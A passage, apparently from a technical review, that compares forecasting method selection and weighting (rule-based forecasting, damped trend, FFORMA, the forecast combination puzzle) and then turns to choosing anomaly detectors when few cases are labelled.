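| No signs of instability | 19 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| More than two signs of instability | 20 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
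| Significant trend | 104 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| No significant trend | 22 | 1.06 | 0.96 |

On unstable series, or when the causal forces were unknown, the rules did about as well as equal weights, so using them carried little risk. But this analysis is weaker evidence than the validation results because it applied the final rules to all 126 series, including the 90 used to calibrate them.

Using causal forces also improved forecasts only when knowledge of them was good. The two researchers coded the forces separately and agreed that they were clear for 79 series. For these series, ignoring the forces would have raised the six-year error by about 17%. For 25 other series, on which the researchers disagreed, using the forces slightly increased the error.

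One rule was tested much more broadly than the rest. In its simplest form, the rule is to ignore the past trend when it runs against the causal forces, as it does in what the researchers call contrary series. Four further collections of data covered Chinese epidemics, consumer products, economic and demographic series, and US Navy personnel. On the contrary series in these collections, the random walk, which ignores the trend, always beat Holt's method. For consumer products several years ahead, the random walk's error was 18.0% and Holt's was 28.1%. To use this rule, an expert needs to supply only the direction of the causal forces, without any weights.

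### The damped trend as a default

A firm considering 99 rules should first ask how well it could do with one good method. Gardner (1999), in *Rule-based Forecasting vs. Damped-trend Exponential Smoothing*, tried this on the same series, using a method he had developed with Eddie McKenzie in the 1980s. Damped-trend smoothing projects the recent trend but lets it fade. If *S* is the current level of the series, *T* its current trend and φ a number between 0 and 1, the forecast for *m* periods ahead is

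*S* + (φ + φ² + … + φ*ᵐ*)*T*

With a level of 100, a trend of 10 and φ = 0.8, the forecast is 108 for the next period and 129.5 for the sixth, and it never reaches 140. Without damping, the sixth-period forecast would be 160 and later forecasts would keep rising.

A program estimates φ from each series' past data, so the method adapts to the series. A steady trend gives a φ near 1, and an erratic one gives a low φ. Gardner (2015) reports in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend* that when he and McKenzie fitted the method to the 3,003 series of the third M competition, 84% of the series had some damping, and about half of those had a negligible trend in their forecasts. Estimating φ therefore does part of what Collopy and Armstrong used dozens of rules to do.

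Gardner also compared his results with those of Vokurka, Flores and Pearce (1996), in *Automatic feature identification and graphical support in rule-based forecasting*. Their program detects the features of a series and selects a method without human help. The table gives each method's MdAPE, averaged over the three validation sets in proportion to their size:

| Method | One year ahead | Six years ahead |
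|---|---|---|
| Damped trend | 2.8% | 14.8% |
| Collopy and Armstrong's rules | 3.0% | 11.9% |
| Equal weights, Collopy and Armstrong | 3.5% | 20.7% |
| Vokurka's automatic program | 3.6% | 17.0% |
| Equal weights, Vokurka | 6.9% | 21.3% |
| Random walk | 5.8% | 26.0% |

One year ahead, the damped trend was slightly more accurate than the rules. Six years ahead, the rules' error was 2.9 percentage points lower on average, but the damped trend alone gave two thirds of the rules' improvement over equal weights. In the last validation set, its six-year error was 12.8%, compared with 14.2% for the rules. The rules might have been worth the effort for a firm that plans six years ahead, but they would not have helped one that forecasts only next year's sales.

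The General Motors series shows what the rules could add. Gardner called it the worst of three series whose growth rate changed drastically once the forecast period began. Sales had fallen by 10% over the last six years of the data, so the method projected a further decline, but sales then grew strongly. A program could not have detected the strike from the numbers alone. When Gardner dropped General Motors and one other difficult series from the first validation set, the damped trend's six-year error fell from 16.9% to 12.3%, slightly below the rules' 13.0% on the full set. Removing just two of 18 series changed the result this much, which is a reason to treat the averages as rough. Gardner could not test the differences for significance because he did not have the other researchers' errors for each series.

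The damped trend also involved some human judgment. Gardner's program adjusted outliers automatically, but he cut irrelevant early data from 16 of the 126 series after looking at graphs. He also fitted the method by minimising the average absolute error, although most researchers minimised squared error. Across all 126 series, his version had errors of 2.6% at one year and 14.8% at six years. Without the outlier adjustment or the cuts, the errors were 3.3% and 15.9%. The cleaning made little difference at six years, but the method's small lead over the rules at one year might depend on it.

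The two equal-weights rows differ because they average different methods. The random walk has the same errors in both studies, so the series and the error measure must match. Collopy and Armstrong took their combination from the records of the M competition, where it averaged several smoothing methods, including Holt's and Brown's. Vokurka and his colleagues averaged the methods in their own program. These included simple exponential smoothing, which lags behind a growing series, and 87% of the series had an upward trend. This may explain why their average did worse than the random walk one year ahead. At that horizon, the rules' error is 13% below that of Collopy and Armstrong's combination and 57% below that of Vokurka's, so the rules' measured advantage depends heavily on which combination is the benchmark.

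### Rules without people

Vokurka's program allows a direct test of selection because the damped trend was one of the methods it could choose. The damped trend alone, fitted to squared error as in the program but without any cleaning, matched the program's one-year error of 3.4% across all 126 series. Its errors were slightly higher two and three years ahead and lower after that, with 15.4% at six years compared with the program's 17.7%. Always using the damped trend was therefore about as accurate as the selection rules at short horizons and more accurate at long ones. When people looked at each series and picked the method themselves, the six-year error was 15.1%, which was 2.6 points lower than the program's but only 0.3 points lower than the damped trend's.

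Collopy and Armstrong's system was harder to automate because people had to code many of its features. Adya, Collopy and colleagues estimated in *An Application of Rule-based Forecasting to a Situation Lacking Domain Knowledge* (2000) that two experts needed about five minutes to code each series, or more than 200 hours for the third M competition. They wrote simple statistical tests to detect six of the features. When they used the tests on 122 of the old series in *Automatic Identification of Time Series Features for Rule-Based Forecasting* (2001), accuracy stayed about the same for 30% of the series, improved for half of the rest and fell for the other half.

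While rewriting the program, Adya and colleagues found that ten of the 99 rules differed between the code and the published article. Correcting them did not significantly change the results. They then removed Brown's method, which cut the rules from 99 to 64. On the last validation set, this raised the one-year error from 2.5% to 2.8% and the six-year error from 12.9% to 13.9%. The system's accuracy evidently did not depend on most of its rules being exactly right, much as a weighted sum can stay accurate despite errors in its weights.

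One number, the damping rate in Rule 89, did need a large correction. The competition's series often had labels as brief as "Sales", so the researchers treated all causal forces as unknown. Rule 89 shrinks the trend in that case, originally by 5% a year. New calibration runs raised this to 40% for annual data, changed it to 10% for quarterly data and lowered it to 3% for monthly data. The experts were right to be cautious when the causal forces are unknown, but their annual rate was too low by a factor of eight in the new setting. After six years, 5% damping leaves 77% of the annual trend and 40% leaves 8%.

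With these changes, the rules were substantially more accurate than equal weights on the annual series, even without knowledge of causal forces. This contradicts the earlier result for series with unknown forces, but that result came from only 22 series. The rules, which experts had developed on annual data, did not improve on equal weights for quarterly, monthly and other short-period data. Holt's method by itself was more accurate than the rules at the shortest horizons during calibration, and the researchers added a rule that gave it all the starting weight on stable series.

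### A checklist drawn from experiments

Armstrong later tried to condense the results of many experiments into a single checklist. In the working paper *Golden Rule of Forecasting*, Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2014) advise forecasters to be conservative, that is, consistent with everything already known about the situation and about forecasting methods. Their 28 guidelines include combining forecasts, damping uncertain trends and hiding the purpose of a forecast from the person who makes it. They found 150 experimental comparisons, all of which supported the guidelines, and reported that following a single guideline reduced error by 28% on average.

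The figures had changed by the time of publication. *Golden rule of forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2015) counted papers instead of comparisons and found that 102 of 105 supported the guidelines. The average error reduction rose to 31%, but only because the paper switched to a geometric average; the ordinary average of the published figures is still 28%. Some individual figures changed much more. The benefit of reducing seasonal adjustments that vary from year to year fell from 25% to 4%, and the benefit of damping the trend in unstable series rose from 5% to 12%.

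The average covers only the 20 guidelines with a measured effect and counts each equally. Ten of the 20 rest on a single paper. The reductions average 35% for these ten and 26% for the other ten. If every paper counted equally, the overall average would be 25%.

The figure also depends on what each study used for comparison. Structured analogies, in which experts rate how closely past events resemble the present one, reduced error by 57%, but mostly compared with unaided judgement. Selecting methods suited to the situation reduced error by 18%, and rule-based forecasting accounts for much of that. Armstrong and his colleagues report that rule-based forecasting had 18% less error than equal weights at one year and 42% less at six years, although the 1992 article gives 13% for one year. Compared with the damped trend, the average reduction over the two horizons would be about 7%, not 31%. A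 firm that already uses a good default method should therefore expect a smaller gain than the checklist reports.

The gains from separate guidelines cannot simply accumulate. If five guidelines each removed 31% of the remaining error, together they would remove 84% of the original error, and ten would remove 98%. Reductions that large are implausible, so many of the effects must overlap or apply only in particular situations. The studies behind the 31% figure tested guidelines separately and did not test the whole checklist.

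Armstrong and his colleagues followed references, asked researchers for relevant papers, and wrote to the lead authors they cited. 84% of those authors replied, which should have caught many errors in summarizing their work. But the search was not neutral, because Armstrong and his colleagues derived the guidelines from their own principle after he had spent decades reviewing this literature, and they decided which method in each study was the conservative one. The count of 102 to 3 is therefore good evidence that many of the guidelines help, but much weaker evidence for an average effect of 28% or 31%.

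Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Is there a Golden Rule?*, looked for cases where the rule would fail. They tested seven methods on 998 monthly series from the third M competition. ARIMA, which they regarded as breaking the rule, came second overall, behind the damped trend. It was about 35% more accurate than simpler methods, such as simple exponential smoothing, on series where the ranking of the methods stayed much the same over time.

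In their other case, they forecast the monthly price of petrol from its past price, the price of crude oil, housing starts and unemployment. They compared fully equal weights with regression to test the checklist's advice to make weights more equal when their effects are uncertain. Equal weights did worse overall. With only 24 months of data, equal weights were marginally better up to six months ahead but 5.9% worse beyond that. The theory of equal weights would predict this, because the past price matters far more here than the other predictors.

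Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2015), in *Golden rule of forecasting rearticulated*, replied that the damped trend had won the first test and satisfied most of the relevant guidelines. Fildes and Petropoulos had classified the same method as failing the rule because it allowed for both trend and season, although they accepted that its damping was conservative. If experienced forecasters cannot agree on whether a method follows the rule, the method's success is weak evidence that the rule works. Green and his colleagues accepted that another study counted against the rule, which would make the count 102 to 4, and they expected that more studies were missing.

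Other commentators doubted that people could use the checklist as intended. Soyer and Hogarth (2015), in *The golden rule of forecasting*, thought some instructions were too vague and others, such as including every important variable, were too burdensome. Goodwin (2015), in *Is a more liberal approach to conservatism needed in forecasting?*, supported several of the principles but argued that forecasters can have good reasons to depart from them.

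Gardner objected to three of the four guidelines about trends. One tells forecasters to pull a recent trend back towards the long-term trend when the two conflict. He knew of no evidence for this, and pointed out that it would produce forecasts that are too high when a product's growth phase ends. Another tells them to ignore a trend that runs against causal forces. It has better evidence behind it, but he doubted that forecasters could detect a change in those forces in time. He would let the data determine how much to damp a trend, and proposed adding a guideline to run the damped trend first.

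## Choosing and weighting forecasting methods from past performance

Analysts can use past results to choose a method or decide how much weight to give each one, as well as to damp a trend. They measure the noise in many series, record each method's errors on those series, and estimate how the errors vary with the noise. These estimates serve the same purpose as experts' ratings in a scoring table of how well each method copes with noise, but they are based on outcomes.

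### Learning from the features of a series

In *Accuracy of Forecasting* (1979), Makridakis and Hibon tested methods on 111 series and fitted regression equations that relate accuracy to each series' internal characteristics. Each coefficient resembles a cell score because it gives the expected change in error when a feature changes. With one equation per method, an analyst can measure the features of a new series and pick the method with the lowest predicted error.

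A simple regression, like a scoring table, adds up separate effects, but if-then rules can allow for features whose effects depend on each other. *Combining and selecting forecasting models using rule based induction* (1997) describes a program that used a training set of series and their features to derive rules for choosing a method, or a combination of methods, for each new series. These rules served the same purpose as Collopy and Armstrong's but didn't require expert interviews, and the early results were promising.

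*Model selection in univariate time series forecasting using discriminant analysis* treats the choice of method as a classification problem. It uses discriminant analysis, a statistical technique that assigns cases to groups, to match each series with a suitable forecasting method. Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Simple versus complex selection rules for forecasting many time series*, write that selecting methods by the features of a series has had some success, but they consider the rules complex.

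The best-known recent version, FFORMA (feature-based forecast model averaging), came second in the M4 competition. It uses the features of a series to weight several methods instead of choosing one (Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2020). *Methodology* (Montero-Manso, 2018), a description written for the competition, explains how it works.

The team built a training set from the competition's series. They removed the end of each series, applied nine standard methods to the rest, and measured each method's error on the removed part. The methods ranged from repeating the last value to ARIMA, exponential smoothing and a small neural network.

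They also calculated 42 features of each series, such as its length and the number of times it crosses its own median. To measure trend strength, for example, a program removes the seasonal pattern and splits the rest into a trend and a remainder. The strength is 1 minus the remainder's variance divided by the variance of the seasonally adjusted series, or 0 if the result is negative. If the remainder has a fifth of the seasonally adjusted series' variance, the strength is 0.8.

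Boosted decision trees then turn the 42 features into nine numbers, one per method. If *y*ᵢ is the number for method *i*, its weight is

*w*ᵢ = exp(*y*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*y*ⱼ)

This makes every weight positive and the total equal to 1. For example, three methods with outputs of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program adjusts the trees to minimise the sum of *w*ᵢ*L*ᵢ over all methods and series, where *L*ᵢ is the error of method *i* on the removed part. To forecast a new series, it measures the features, calculates the weights and uses them to average the nine forecasts.

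FFORMA's training formula does not account for errors that cancel. If sales turn out to be 110 and two equally weighted methods forecast 100 and 120, the formula gives an error of 10, although the average of the two forecasts is right. FFORMA therefore learns which methods suit a series, but not which methods complement each other. The benefit, as Montero-Manso points out, is that its weights are less likely to overfit than those of an unrestricted combination.

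In *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation*, Ankile and Krange (2022) report that FFORMA had 14% lower loss than a simple average of its nine methods. But that average is easy to beat because it gives crude methods, such as repeating the last value, as much weight as better ones. Exponential smoothing alone is a good default and a harder benchmark, and FFORMA had about 4% less error than it did in the M4 results in *FFORMPP* (2019).

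*FFORMPP* also introduces a different scheme, which predicts each method's error from the features of the series. When it used the predictions to combine four methods, its error was about 2% lower than that of exponential smoothing. When it used them to pick a single method, its error was about 9% higher. The features held useful information, but picking one method was a poor way to use it. *Evaluating State of the Art, Forecasting Ensembles- and Meta-learning Strategies* (2022) likewise found averaging more robust than selection or stacking on the M4 data, except for daily series. (Stacking means fitting a model that takes the methods' forecasts as its inputs.)

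FFORMA still relies on people to choose its 42 features, but later work suggests this may be unnecessary. *Forecast with Forecasts* (2020) replaced the features with measures of how much the methods' forecasts differ from one another, and had less error than FFORMA on the M4 data as a whole. Using both kinds of information worked better still. Ankile and Krange also beat FFORMA with features that a neural network generated, but they used a more varied set of methods too, which may explain part of the improvement.

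### Choosing by track record

A firm can ignore the features and look at how each method has performed on the series it wants to forecast. In an early test that Armstrong describes, Makridakis (1990) compared exponential smoothing without a trend, Holt's method, the damped trend and a long-memory autoregressive model on 111 series. For each series and forecasting horizon, he found the method with the lowest past error and used it on later data. When methods had performed about equally, he averaged them. This was more accurate than using one model for all horizons, and slightly more accurate than equal weights.

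The other test was Fildes's study of telephone lines in 263 localities, where choosing a method separately for each locality helped only for forecasts twelve months ahead. Even then, it did no better than averaging the forecasts of his two methods. One was a version of Holt's method that adjusted for large shifts, and the other was a robust trend, which projects the median of past changes. For choosing a single default method, *Evaluation of Aggregate and Individual Forecast Method Selection Rules* advises comparing the methods across many series and several periods, because sampling variability can distort the comparison.

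Fildes and Petropoulos used 12 methods to forecast 998 monthly series up to 18 months ahead. Knowing in advance which method would be best for each series would have reduced error by 25% to 30% compared with using the best single method for all of them.

They then tested four rules that a firm could use in practice. The worst rule picked the method that had fitted the past data most closely, since a flexible method can fit noise. The best rule picked the method with the lowest past forecast error, averaged over all horizons. Among pools of two to four methods with weakly correlated errors, this rule beat a single default method in 88% of 611 cases and equal weights in 90%.

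The gain in accuracy was modest. Over all 998 series, the best strategy had 4.7% less error than the damped trend applied to seasonally adjusted data, and it missed most of the gain that perfect selection would have given. Fildes and Petropoulos identified that strategy from its results on the test data, so a firm that had to choose a strategy beforehand should expect a smaller gain.

Choosing a forecasting method by its past performance works only if the methods that did well keep doing well. Fildes and Petropoulos measured this stability by how closely the methods' ranking at each date matched their average ranking. In the most stable quarter of the series, choosing a method for each series gave 1% less error than using one default method for all of them, and 8.7% less than combining methods. In the other 749 series, combining was usually the safest choice.

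The single default was usually better where one method, Theta, had already been among the top three. Individual selection was better in 74% of cases where Theta had not been. These classifications use only earlier data, so a firm can check its own records for stability and a dominant method before adopting a selection rule.

*An Evaluation of Rules for Selecting an Extrapolation Model* found more support for choosing by past fit. It tested six such rules for choosing among seven exponential smoothing models of yearly sales. The rules improved accuracy and helped avoid large errors, though combining the rules produced the most accurate forecasts. The seven models belong to one family, which may make their past fit easier to compare than that of twelve very different methods.

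### The forecast combination puzzle

A simple average of forecasts often outperforms a combination with weights estimated from past errors, even though those weights favor the methods with better records. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) credits Stock and Watson with naming this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004.

A case with two forecasts shows how it can happen. Suppose neither forecast is systematically too high or too low, their errors have variances σ₁² and σ₂², and the covariance of the errors is σ₁₂. The weight on forecast 1 that gives the lowest expected squared error is

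*w*\* = (σ₂² − σ₁₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂)

With variances of 4 and 6 and a covariance of 3, *w*\* is 0.75. The combined forecast then has an error variance of 3.75, compared with 4.00 for equal weights. Even perfect weights would reduce the squared error by only 6%.

Using a weight that differs from the best one by *d* adds *d*²(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂) to the squared error, or 4*d*² here. Equal weights differ from the best weight by 0.25. If errors are independent over time, a weight estimated from *n* past forecasts is typically off by about √(0.94/*n*), which is 0.31 for ten forecasts and 0.15 for 40. The firm therefore needs about 15 past forecasts before estimating the weight improves on equal weights. With more methods, it needs many more, for the same reason that regression needs many cases to beat equal weights.

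This example combines two explanations that *Forecast combinations* (2022) reviews. Smith and Wallis (2009) emphasised the error in estimating the weights. When the best weights are equal or nearly equal, estimating them mostly adds noise. Elliott (2011) calculated how much the best weights can improve on equal ones, and found that the improvement is often too small to offset the estimation error.

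Claeskens and colleagues (2016) added that estimated weights are random. A weighted average of unbiased forecasts can therefore be biased, and its variance can be larger than with fixed weights.

Another suspected cause is that the process behind the data changes. A weight that was best before a recession may be wrong after it, and a longer record does not help if most of it comes from a period unlike the present.

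In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) dispute that the kind of estimation error Smith and Wallis described fully explains the puzzle. Smith and Wallis had assumed that the best weights were equal, in which case no estimate could beat a simple average. Frazier and colleagues simulated cases in which the best weights were unequal and found that the puzzle persisted. They attributed much of it to the statistical tests. When the best weight was 0.25, a standard test detected the advantage over equal weights less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000.

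Frazier and colleagues attribute the weakness of the tests to the usual two-step procedure, in which analysts fit each forecasting model separately and then estimate the weights. Noise from fitting the models can hide the effect of the weights. They recommend estimating the models and weights together, and show that this removes the puzzle in a forecast of daily stock returns.

Weak tests can explain why researchers often find no significant difference between estimated and equal weights, but not, by themselves, why estimated weights sometimes produce much larger errors. The one-step remedy also has limited use, because a firm cannot refit the models that an outside expert or a supplier's software relies on.

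Small samples are common in practice. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) combined a seasonal forecast with a shorter-range one using only 19 past pairs of forecasts and observations. One forecast was clearly better, which should favour unequal weights, yet the more complex combination methods generally did worse than the simpler ones. Combining the forecasts still beat using either one alone.

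Learning theory suggests that finding good weights takes more data than finding a good method. In *CRPS Learning*, Berrisch and Ziel (2021) give the best possible rates for each. With *K* methods and *t* past forecasts, a learning procedure's average extra loss shrinks at best in proportion to log(*K*)/*t* when compared with the best single method, and √(log(*K*)/*t*) when compared with the best weighted average. At these rates, cutting the extra loss to a tenth takes ten times as much data for the best method and a hundred times as much for the best weights. The best weighted average is at least as accurate as the best single method, so the extra data may eventually lead to a better forecast.

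### Keeping fitted weights under control

A firm with a short record can limit how far the weights move. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, start from prior weights that reflect each forecaster's past accuracy, then reduce the weight of forecasts that are far from the current average. In one version of the method, the weights minimise

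Σ *w*ᵢ²(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)² + λ Σ (*w*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ)²

Here *f*ᵢ is a forecast, *f̄* is the simple mean of the forecasts, *s*ᵢ is a prior weight and λ controls how closely the final weights follow the prior ones. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

Suppose three forecasters predict 100, 104 and 111, and their past accuracy gives them prior weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. With λ = 36, the final weights are 0.45, 0.36 and 0.19, and the combined forecast is 103.5. The prior weights alone would give 103.0 and the simple mean 105.0.

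Su and colleagues tested the average of six such versions on 154 series of Walmart sales from the M5 competition. They used the first 21 days of the teams' forecasts to learn the weights and the next seven days to test them. Their comparison included stacking, which in this case regresses past sales on the teams' past forecasts and uses the coefficients as weights. The table gives the change in error relative to the simple mean, so positive numbers are worse:

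| Number of teams | Team with the best record | Stacking | Prior weights alone | Regularised method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +10% | +24% | +1% | −2% |
| 10 | +12% | +58% | 0% | −5% |
| 15 | +13% | +166% | −2% | −5% |
| 20 | +10% | +554% | −3% | −4% |
| 50 | +5% | +115% | −4% | −6% |

Stacking failed because it had too little data to estimate so many weights. It did worst with 20 teams, when it had almost as many coefficients as days of history. The regression penalized large coefficients, but it allowed negative weights and did not require the weights to add up to 1. Choosing the team with the best record on each series also did worse than the simple mean, whatever the number of teams.

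The regularised method performed best at every size, but by only 2% to 6%, and some of that advantage came from the prior weights. The choice of teams mattered much more. The simple mean of the top five teams had 34% less error than the competition's exponential smoothing benchmark. However, Su and colleagues picked the teams from the official leaderboard, which reflects results on the same days they used for testing. A firm could not have known in advance which teams would lead, and it might gain more from unequal weights with a more mixed group of forecasters.

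Su and colleagues also tested the method on the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running panel whose members predict the American economy. For each quarter from 2000 to mid-2025, they learned the weights from the previous 16 quarters. Compared with the simple mean, the regularised method had 4.1% less error for GDP growth, 5.7% less for changes in unemployment and 2.5% less for inflation, while stacking had 43% to 72% more error.

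Weighting by past accuracy alone did worse than the simple mean in eight of nine comparisons on this survey. Su and colleagues suggest that changes in the panel's membership made past performance a less reliable guide. Track records may also be less reliable in a firm whose analysts or suppliers change often.

### Enough data to fit the weights

Fitted weights do better when many cases share them. In *Which Model, For Which Variable?*, Fracarolli and Riezler (2026) forecast 94 variables for intensive-care patients, such as heart rate, laboratory results and drug doses, over the next 24 hours. They used five databases of 4,490 to 77,115 hospital stays each, and fitted one set of weights per variable to the forecasts of 14 models.

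These weights had to be non-negative and add up to 1. For variables with few observations, they were pulled towards a simple ranking formula, which weighted the five best models for each variable in the ratio 1 : ½ : ⅓ : ¼ : ⅕. With *n* observations, the fitted weights had a share of *n*/(*n* + 500) in the final weights and the formula had the rest, so the two had equal influence at 500 observations.

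Compared with the best single model for the whole database, the approaches reduced squared error on new patients by these averages:

| Approach | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|
| Best model for each variable | 3.8% |
| Five best models for each variable, equal weights | 7.0% |
| Five best models for each variable, weighted by rank | 7.2% |
| Fitted and constrained weights | 8.7% |

Selection achieved less than half the gain from fitted weights, while equal weights on five well-chosen models achieved about four fifths of it. An analyst still needs past results to choose the five, but only has to rank the models. An 8.7% reduction in squared error is about a 4.4% reduction in root mean squared error, the measure Su and colleagues used, so the gains in the two studies are similar in size.

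Some of the fitted weights make medical sense. Copying the last value received no weight for heart rate, which nurses and monitors record often. For lactate, which is measured about 150 times less often, it received a weight of 0.29, more than any other model. An expert could have predicted the direction of that difference, but probably not its size.

Fracarolli and Riezler also cite 2025 work by Bosch and colleagues in which stacking beat both individual models and simple averages on 50 general-purpose data sets. Those data sets had to be large enough to train both the forecasting models and the stacking model. The combination puzzle is therefore a good reason to reject fitted weights only when the record is short.

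### Retrospective studies of technology forecasts

Technology forecasts rarely come in long series, so researchers have to collect old predictions and check whether they came true. Fye and colleagues did this in 2013 and compared the accuracy of different types of forecasting methods. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones.

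Evidence of this kind could fill the accuracy column of a scoring table, but it is weaker than a contest in which every method forecasts the same series. Forecasters choose quantitative methods when they have data and a measurable target, and those questions may be easier. Suppose, hypothetically, that quantitative and expert methods are both right 60% of the time on measurable questions and 20% of the time on the rest. If 80% of quantitative forecasts and 30% of expert forecasts concern measurable questions, the quantitative forecasts will be right 52% of the time and the expert forecasts 32%. A table based on these totals would rate quantitative methods higher, even though both kinds of method are equally accurate on each type of question.

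The sample of old forecasts can also distort the result, because researchers can score only predictions that were published, kept, and specific enough to check. If one type of method more often produced forecasts that were vague or forgotten, its measured accuracy is a poor guide to its usual performance. Adjusting for subject and horizon helps, but it can't account for every reason a forecaster had for choosing a method.

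### Pretrained models

A pretrained forecasting model is a neural network that, after training on a large collection of time series, can forecast a new series without further fitting. If one such model were best in almost every case, a firm could use it by default and would gain little from choosing among methods.

There is no sign so far in the hospital study that pretrained models replace combination. Fracarolli and Riezler included two, Moirai and TiRex-2, which made combination more useful. Both were only moderately accurate, but they received weight because their errors differed most from those of the other trained models. However, the study covers one specialised field, and the researchers could not rule out that the models had seen some of the public hospital data during training.

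Fitted weights gained less when Fracarolli and Riezler added boosted trees, ARIMA and exponential smoothing, because the trees became the best single model in all five databases. The weights' advantage over the best single model fell from 6.1–11.0% to 2.9–5.9%, and equal weights on the same models no longer beat it. A stronger default model leaves less for any selection or weighting scheme to add, and a pretrained model that was as strong in its field would probably have the same effect.

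*The Simulacrum* (2026) pretrains a neural network on artificial series to choose between ARIMA and exponential smoothing or to weight them. For the weighting task, each series is a mixture of the two with a random weight between 0 and 1, so the right weight is known and any number of training cases can be generated. This avoids the shortage of past data that causes much of the combination puzzle, but the weights will be good only if real series behave like the artificial ones.

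Medeiros and Pinto (2025), in *Time Series Embedding and Combination of Forecasts*, use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own choices, to change the selected model over time. They test this method on the M4 data and the Survey of Professional Forecasters, where a simple average is hard to beat.

A language model could also pick a forecasting method from a description of the data. The closest evidence is Wen and colleagues' fine-tuned model, which picked the better of two AI methods in 77% of pairs. Even that accuracy would not guarantee lower forecast errors. Suppose a firm switches from its default method whenever a model predicts that another is better, and the prediction is right 77% of the time. If a good switch cuts the error by 2% and a bad one raises it by 10%, the average error would rise by about 0.8%.

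## Choosing a detection method when few cases are labelled

A firm that forecasts sales learns at the end of each month how wrong it was, but a firm that looks for fraudulent payments may never find out about the frauds it missed. Detection methods search for anomalies, cases that don't fit the rest of the data. Anomalies are usually rare, and few cases have a label recording whether someone found them to be anomalies.

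The few labelled cases are a biased sample. Investigators mostly check the payments that the current detector flags, so the firm's records contain many of that detector's false alarms and few of its misses. If a rival detector would have caught other frauds, the records don't show it. This leaves little data for fitting weights, which makes expert ratings more tempting here than in forecasting.

### False alarms and missed cases

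Most detectors give every case a score, and the firm investigates the cases above a threshold. A false alarm is a normal case above the threshold, and a missed case is an anomaly below it. Lowering the threshold catches more anomalies but raises more false alarms, so the best detector depends on how serious each kind of error is for the firm.

Suppose a firm handles 10,000 legitimate payments and 100 frauds, and each false alarm costs $1. Its total cost depends on the cost of a missed fraud:

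| Detector | Frauds missed | False alarms | Total if a miss costs $5 | Total if a miss costs $20 | Total if a miss costs $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40 | 50 | $250 | $850 | $4,050 |
| Moderate | 20 | 200 | $300 | $600 | $2,200 |
| Sensitive | 5 | 1,000 | $1,025 | $1,100 | $1,500 |

The cautious detector ranks first when a miss costs $5 and last when it costs $100. The ranking also depends on the base rate, which is the share of cases that are anomalies. If there were only 10 frauds and each detector caught the same proportion as before, a $100 miss would give total costs of $450, $400 and $1,050. The sensitive detector would fall from first place to last because fraud was rarer. A general rating for "accuracy" cannot account for the costs or the base rate, but a firm can often estimate both.

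Researchers usually compare detectors without choosing a threshold. The ROC curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal cases flagged, at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC does not account for costs or the base rate of anomalies, so the detector with the highest AUC may not be the cheapest for a particular firm. Some studies instead use average precision, which summarises the share of flagged cases that are anomalies. A random detector's average precision is roughly the base rate.

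A few labels are not enough to compare good detectors. An AUC of 0.80 measured on *m* labelled anomalies and many normal cases has a standard error of about 0.27/√*m*, by a standard approximation, which is 0.06 for 20 anomalies and 0.03 for 100. Good detectors often differ by less than 0.06 in AUC, so 20 confirmed frauds may not be enough to tell which of two detectors is better, let alone to set weights for a dozen detectors.

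### Testing the textbook advice

Textbooks and reviews often match detectors to types of anomaly. A global anomaly is far from all the normal data, while a local anomaly is unusual only when compared with similar cases. For example, a $3,000 payment might be ordinary for a bank's customers as a whole but odd for a student. Clustered anomalies resemble one another, as when a criminal repeats a trick. In a dependency anomaly, each value is ordinary but the combination is not.

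*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 methods on 57 data sets. None of the 14 unsupervised methods, which used no labels, was statistically better than the others overall.

Han and colleagues then tested the advice about types directly. They modelled the normal cases in real data sets and generated artificial anomalies of one type at a time. The best unsupervised method for local anomalies was the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares how crowded the data are around a case with how crowded they are around its neighbours. The best for global and dependency anomalies was k-nearest neighbours (kNN), which measures the distance to the closest cases. The best for clustered anomalies, on which LOF did poorly, was the one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the data.

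Knowing the type of anomaly often helped more than having labels. On local anomalies, only one method that learned from labels outperformed LOF, and it needed labels for more than half of the anomalies to do so. But these conditions were ideal for the textbook advice, because the artificial anomalies followed the textbook definitions and each data set contained only one type.

In *ADBench*'s main comparison, where the anomaly types were mixed and unknown, a few labels helped much more. Most semi-supervised methods, which combine a few labels with unlabelled data, beat the best unsupervised method when only 1% of the anomalies were labelled. Most fully supervised methods needed 10% to do so.

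Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes (2023), in *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data*, looked for the same pattern in naturally occurring anomalies. They ran 32 unsupervised methods on 52 data sets, averaging each method's AUC over a range of sensible settings, and dropped three data sets on which almost every method failed. The rest fell into two groups according to which methods did well on them, and the researchers called these groups local and global:

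| Method | All 49 data sets | 12 local | 37 global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended isolation forest | 0.773 | 0.614 | 0.824 |
| Nearest neighbours (kNN) | 0.766 | 0.740 | 0.774 |
| LOF | 0.630 | 0.713 | 0.603 |

An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and gives high scores to cases that are separated after few splits. The extended version, which splits in more varied directions, was the best method on global data, and kNN was the best on local data. A firm that always recognised which type it had and used the best method for it would have an average AUC of 0.803, compared with 0.773 if it always used the forest. Choosing by type would give a higher average than the forest as long as the firm recognised each type more than about 56% of the time.

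That is a low standard, but these figures overstate how well the selection rule would work in practice. Bouman and colleagues grouped the data sets using the methods' own results, which they could calculate only because the data had labels. A firm with new, unlabelled data could not find its group this way. The grouping has some independent support, because two data sets that earlier researchers had built to contain local and global anomalies fell into the expected groups.

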